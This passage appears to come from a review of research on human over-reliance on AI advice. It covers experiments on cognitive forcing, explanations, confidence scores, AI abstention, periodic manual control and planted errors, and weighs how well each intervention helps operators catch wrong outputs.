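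Participants rated the systems with cognitive forcing as more complex but not harder to use. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they least liked and trusted. A hospital that chose its software based on doctors' preferences could therefore pick the version most likely to mislead them.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among those people, over-reliance on the choice of ingredient to remove fell from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the others it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. But when the AI was wrong, the share who removed the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 per cent in the first group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the second. The evidence that the two groups benefit differently is therefore weak.

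Later experiments mostly confirm that the order matters. In a study by Agudo and colleagues that Romeo and Conti review, people judged whether defendants were guilty, and those who saw the AI's assessment first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues tested 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, and found that seeing the AI's answer first made them more accurate overall but also more easily misled by its errors. When the doctors answered first, some relied too much on their own diagnosis and kept it when the AI disagreed, while others came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

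In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 40 people, participants trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look before the AI's suggestion appeared, and the suggestion swayed them more when they had less time to decide afterwards. An air-defence crew with 20 seconds may not have time to form their own judgement first or to consider the suggestion afterwards.

### Why explanations can make wrong outputs more convincing

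A system usually explains its wrong outputs as well as its right ones, and the explanation of a wrong output supports the same wrong conclusion. Explanations are meant to let the operator find flaws in the system's reasoning, but an operator who doesn't know enough to refute the explanation has one more reason to agree with the output.

Mishra and colleagues point out that many explanations describe how the system reached its answer without adding evidence about the case. If software rejects a loan application and reports that the applicant's income mattered most, a bank employee learns something about the software, but not whether the income figure is correct. She may feel she has checked the decision because she has read a reason for it. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which explanations with no useful content still increased trust.

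Explanations can also direct attention away from the evidence that matters. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps that coloured the areas behind the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right, and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists probably concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. But the groups did not differ significantly overall, so these results are only suggestive.

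Making an AI's explanation longer or shorter does not reliably prevent over-reliance. In the experiments that Romeo and Conti review, complex explanations took up mental effort that people needed for the decision, while very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In one test with 41 healthcare workers who screened chemotherapy prescriptions, none of four kinds of explanation significantly improved their ability to spot wrong recommendations.

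### Explanations that make errors easy to see

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy, as the cost-of-checking model predicts. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues drew the AI's proposed path on the maze for half of 340 participants. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could check the suggestion just by following the line.

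The drawn path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which take a lot of work to solve, but made no clear difference in small ones, which people could solve easily. In medium-sized mazes, the estimated effect was about half as large as in large ones, and the data were compatible with no effect. Accuracy also rose in the large mazes, so over-reliance did not fall simply because people rejected more suggestions, including correct ones.

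Another 170 people received the same path in words, as a list such as "left, up, right, up". The list contained all the information in the drawing, but checking it meant tracing each step on the maze. The list did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors even more obvious. For 16 people, the drawn path stopped where it hit a wall, and for 15 others it turned blue from that point. Over-reliance fell further, and the researchers saw no lower limit to it. These groups were very small, but the result makes sense, since hardly anyone will choose an exit that the path visibly fails to reach.

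For other work, it matters whether a wrong output shows a visible sign of its error, like the crossed wall. A false claim in a summary may do so if the software shows the original sentence beside it. Welzel and Vincent cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers from a chatbot, while clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Sources help only if they are real and people open them, and chatbots sometimes invent sources. Sources also don't show what the chatbot left out, because an answer has no links to the documents it omits.

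In many judgements, no error is as easy to see as a maze path that crosses a wall. When software draws a box around a suspicious shadow on a scan, a radiologist can find the shadow faster, but the box doesn't make it easier to tell whether the shadow is cancer. The maze experiments therefore give a good reason to show operators evidence they can check quickly, but little reason to expect the same benefit from explanations in general.

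### Used-car advice split by source

Systems that combine several kinds of data could show what each kind suggests. A car buyer who learns that the photographs look fine but the mileage is suspicious might know where to look more closely. Mishra and colleagues tested this in their used-car experiment, where participants judged whether an asking price was reasonable or too high.

The researchers collected German car listings in June 2026 and asked three automotive experts to judge the prices. They then had the language model GPT-5.1 assess each listing three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both. All participants saw the assessment based on both as the overall advice for 16 listings, and it was right on 75 per cent of them. A quarter of the participants saw only this advice. The others also saw the two separate assessments, an explanation, or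 both.

Across all four groups, people overrode right advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. Right advice was three times as common, so they rejected about 28 per cent of the right advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but they made the correct decision in only 63.9 per cent of trials. Like the tutors who overruled a system more accurate than they were, they would have done better to accept all the advice, which would have made them correct in 75 per cent of trials.

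| What people saw | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct decisions | Expected from random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| With advice by source | 72% | 36% | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% | 59.5% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% | 62.1% |

The last column gives the score people would have got by making the same number of overrides at random. In every group, people scored only about three to five points above that. Accuracy was 5.1 points higher with the richest display than with the plainest, and about 4.6 of those points came from following the AI more often. The richer displays did very little to help people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

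Explanations raised the share of correct outputs that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share of wrong outputs they overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, but that could easily be due to chance. Splitting the advice by source also raised the share of correct outputs that people followed, but it significantly reduced the share of wrong ones they overrode. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, a gain too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

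When the assessments of the photographs and the technical details agreed, people using the split display followed 80.0 per cent of right outputs, up from 70.8, and overrode 25.0 per cent of wrong ones, down from 37.5. When the two assessments disagreed, the split display made practically no difference.

Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its assessments agreed. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, but participants could not know this. Two people who agree after independently inspecting a car usually provide better evidence than one. The mistake was to treat two assessments from the same language model as independent. If the model was wrong about what such cars cost, it could make the same error from the photographs and from the mileage.

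In a system where agreement does predict accuracy, the extra confidence might be justified, and disagreement could be a useful warning. The experiment can't show whether people would learn to use that warning, because participants never found out which of their decisions were correct. Many of them may not have looked at the separate assessments, since the researchers did not record whether they did. The results for wrong advice come from only eight listings where the assessments agreed and eight where they disagreed, so a few unusual cars could have influenced them.

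When the assessments agreed, the display still helped the used-car buyers on average. In 100 such decisions, people would follow about seven more right outputs and three more wrong ones. The display would do net harm only if accepting a wrong output were more than about 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is plausible if a buyer loses thousands of euros on an overpriced car but can easily find another car to buy.

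Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. At first, this would keep users from being persuaded by a display of agreement, but regular users might soon learn that the assessments agree whenever they aren't shown separately. The absence of a split display could then reassure them in the same way.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help an operator decide which outputs to check because, unlike a general warning, it varies from case to case. But a low score indicates only that the system may be wrong, and the operator still has to find a better answer.

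Suppose a system is right on 75 of 100 outputs and marks 40 of them as uncertain, of which 22 are right. Two operators follow all the confident outputs and judge the uncertain cases themselves. If the first operator is right on 26 of those 40 cases, her total rises to 79. If the second is right on only 18, his total falls to 71. Both used the uncertainty marks in the same way, but only the first was better than the system on the marked cases. Cases that are hard for the software are often hard for people too, for example because the photograph is blurred.

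This may explain why displaying a system's confidence has had disappointing results. It had no net benefit in the experiment by Tatasciore et al., and adding a confidence score to the explanation made no significant difference in the meal experiment. Romeo and Conti cite a 2025 study by Tatasciore and Loft in which 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles. Feedback meant to calibrate the students' trust did not help them recognize wrong recommendations.

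Kim and colleagues, whom Welzel and Vincent cite, found that people were less likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answer when it began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". The size of the effect depended on the phrasing. Such phrases are useful only if the chatbot uses them mostly when it is wrong, since people would learn to ignore them if they came with every answer.

### Systems that sometimes decline to answer

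Instead of displaying a low score, a system can withhold its least reliable answers, a practice researchers call abstention. When it does, the operator has no wrong answer to anchor on, but she loses any right answer the system withholds and has to do the whole task herself.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. They analysed data from 455 people, who each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Participants answered first, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. For about half of them, the AI gave advice every time. The rest learned that it would give advice only when that was likely to be useful, and on two of the first six decisions they saw the message "No advice available". Everyone received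 advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

| Self-rated financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 per cent (115 people) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to take advice. Other people became less willing, though this fall could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. People's belief in their own skill predicted how they reacted to abstention, but the accuracy of their first answers did not.

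The experts seem to have tired of constant advice. When the AI always advised, acceptance among experts whose first answer was wrong fell from 56.7 to 41.4 per cent during the experiment. When the AI could abstain, acceptance rose from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 182 decisions. If the pattern is real, a system that gives advice less often could reduce under-reliance among confident professionals, who might otherwise start to ignore it.

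Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to a lower mental burden. Self-rated experts reported less burden with abstention (2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 without it), while other people reported no change. But the researchers estimate that the reduced burden raised the experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15.1, so most of the effect still needs another explanation.

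The experiment does not show whether abstention helps people catch errors. Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them, so nobody could over-rely on wrong advice. The AI also abstained at random, which let the researchers separate people's reaction to abstention from any improvement in the advice. A real system would abstain when it was uncertain, so its remaining outputs should be more accurate. A trial that included wrong advice would need to test whether experts who become more receptive also accept more of that advice.

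The message "No advice available" is important to the design. If a radiology system left an uncertain scan unmarked, the doctor could easily take the missing mark to mean the scan was normal, and abstention would then cause the omission errors it is meant to prevent.

### Returning the task to the operator

The interventions so far change individual decisions, while others try to keep people attentive over a long shift. One is to have the operator temporarily take over from the automation, which makes her look at the instruments again and reminds her how the process behaves.

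*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports a flight simulation experiment. In three 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation handled the engine task. Everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The remaining participants left the engines to the automation throughout.

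All the groups missed many automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups given the ten minutes of manual control detected significantly more failures afterward than before. Unlike most of the training experiments, this one measured omission errors. The benefit continued after the automation took over again, but the experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it does not show how often operators would need to repeat the exercise.

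The ten minutes were about a ninth of the total time, and during them people did three tasks by hand instead of two. In real work, the operator may also do the job worse than the automation would. Handing back control just as an emergency begins could be dangerous. A designer could schedule the handover for quiet periods, but then operators would mostly practise when little was happening.

It is unclear how far the result applies to decision aids. The Polish colonoscopy centres used their AI software only on some days, so their doctors regularly returned to unaided work. Their detection rate without AI still fell, although other causes could explain the drop.

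Returning control only to people who monitor poorly takes less time than returning it to everyone, but the employer has to know who is missing failures. The researchers in the simulation could tell because they had created the failures themselves. Most workplaces would need to plant some failures to find out.

### Planting errors among the real outputs

Airports have done this for many years. Software inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-rays of real luggage. If the screener reports the false weapon, the software displays a message that it was a test, and if she misses it, the software displays a message that she missed it. The method gives screeners practice and feedback during ordinary work and records how many of the false weapons they find.

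People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Planting extra targets for people to find makes targets less rare, which gives people more reason to keep looking.

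In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people who rarely saw a target had mostly become less willing to report one, rather than less able to see it. Making them more willing again is likely to cause more false alarms, in which they report harmless objects as targets.

Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 outputs a day, of which two are wrong. She catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 1 per cent of the right ones, or about ten. After her employer plants 20 more errors, she catches 80 per cent of the real errors but rejects 3 per cent of the right outputs, or about 30. She therefore rejects about 33 more right outputs for each extra real error she catches. That is worthwhile if a rejection means that a colleague takes a second look, but not if it means ignoring a real warning.

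Planted errors must resemble the system's real ones, or operators will learn to recognize the tests. They must also be removed before anyone acts on them, which is easy when a screener presses a button but harder when an analyst's report goes to several offices at once. If tests are too frequent, operators may lose trust in the system, as Bainbridge feared.

An employer should also be careful about judging individuals from the results, because someone who catches 17 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands did not measure whether planting errors also makes people more careful. To find out, a company would have to give one group regular tests with immediate feedback, then compare how that group and a control group handle errors of a new kind.

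### Which interventions hold up

Raees and Papangelis summarize the effects of common interventions in their review of 22 studies. They report benefits from cognitive forcing, second opinions and some explanations that help people reason towards an answer. They find no effect from showing the AI's uncertainty or from explanations that give similar examples or list important features. Each finding rests on one to three studies, so none is firmly established.

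The favourable conclusions have exceptions. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely less on the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. That would help people using an inaccurate system but harm people using an accurate one.

Romeo and Conti reach broadly similar conclusions from 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias, and recommend getting people to engage with the task and verify outputs. In one study they review, 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose between job candidates. People checked more when they knew the AI could make errors, and those who checked more made more accurate decisions. Emphasizing their responsibility had no significant effect. But people who check more may also be better at choosing candidates for other reasons, so making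 everyone check more might help less.

Both reviews rely on the meal experiment for cognitive forcing and on the maze experiments for the effect of effort, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to. The finding that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance is reasonably well supported, since other studies also found that people resist wrong advice better if they answer first. The evidence that it improves decisions overall is much weaker. The best-supported conclusion about explanations is that they help when they make an error quick to see, but the direct evidence for this comes mostly from mazes.

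Neither review assesses periodic manual control or planted errors, which researchers have studied mainly with older kinds of automation. Both methods are meant for long shifts with few errors, whereas most recent experiments on AI advice last less than an hour and include many errors. An air-defence crew or a hospital can't tell from those experiments whether a new display will still work after six months.

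In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were not experts in the task, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Nearly all of the studies had people answer before seeing the AI's answer, so an explanation or confidence score might have a different effect in an office where people see the software's answer first.
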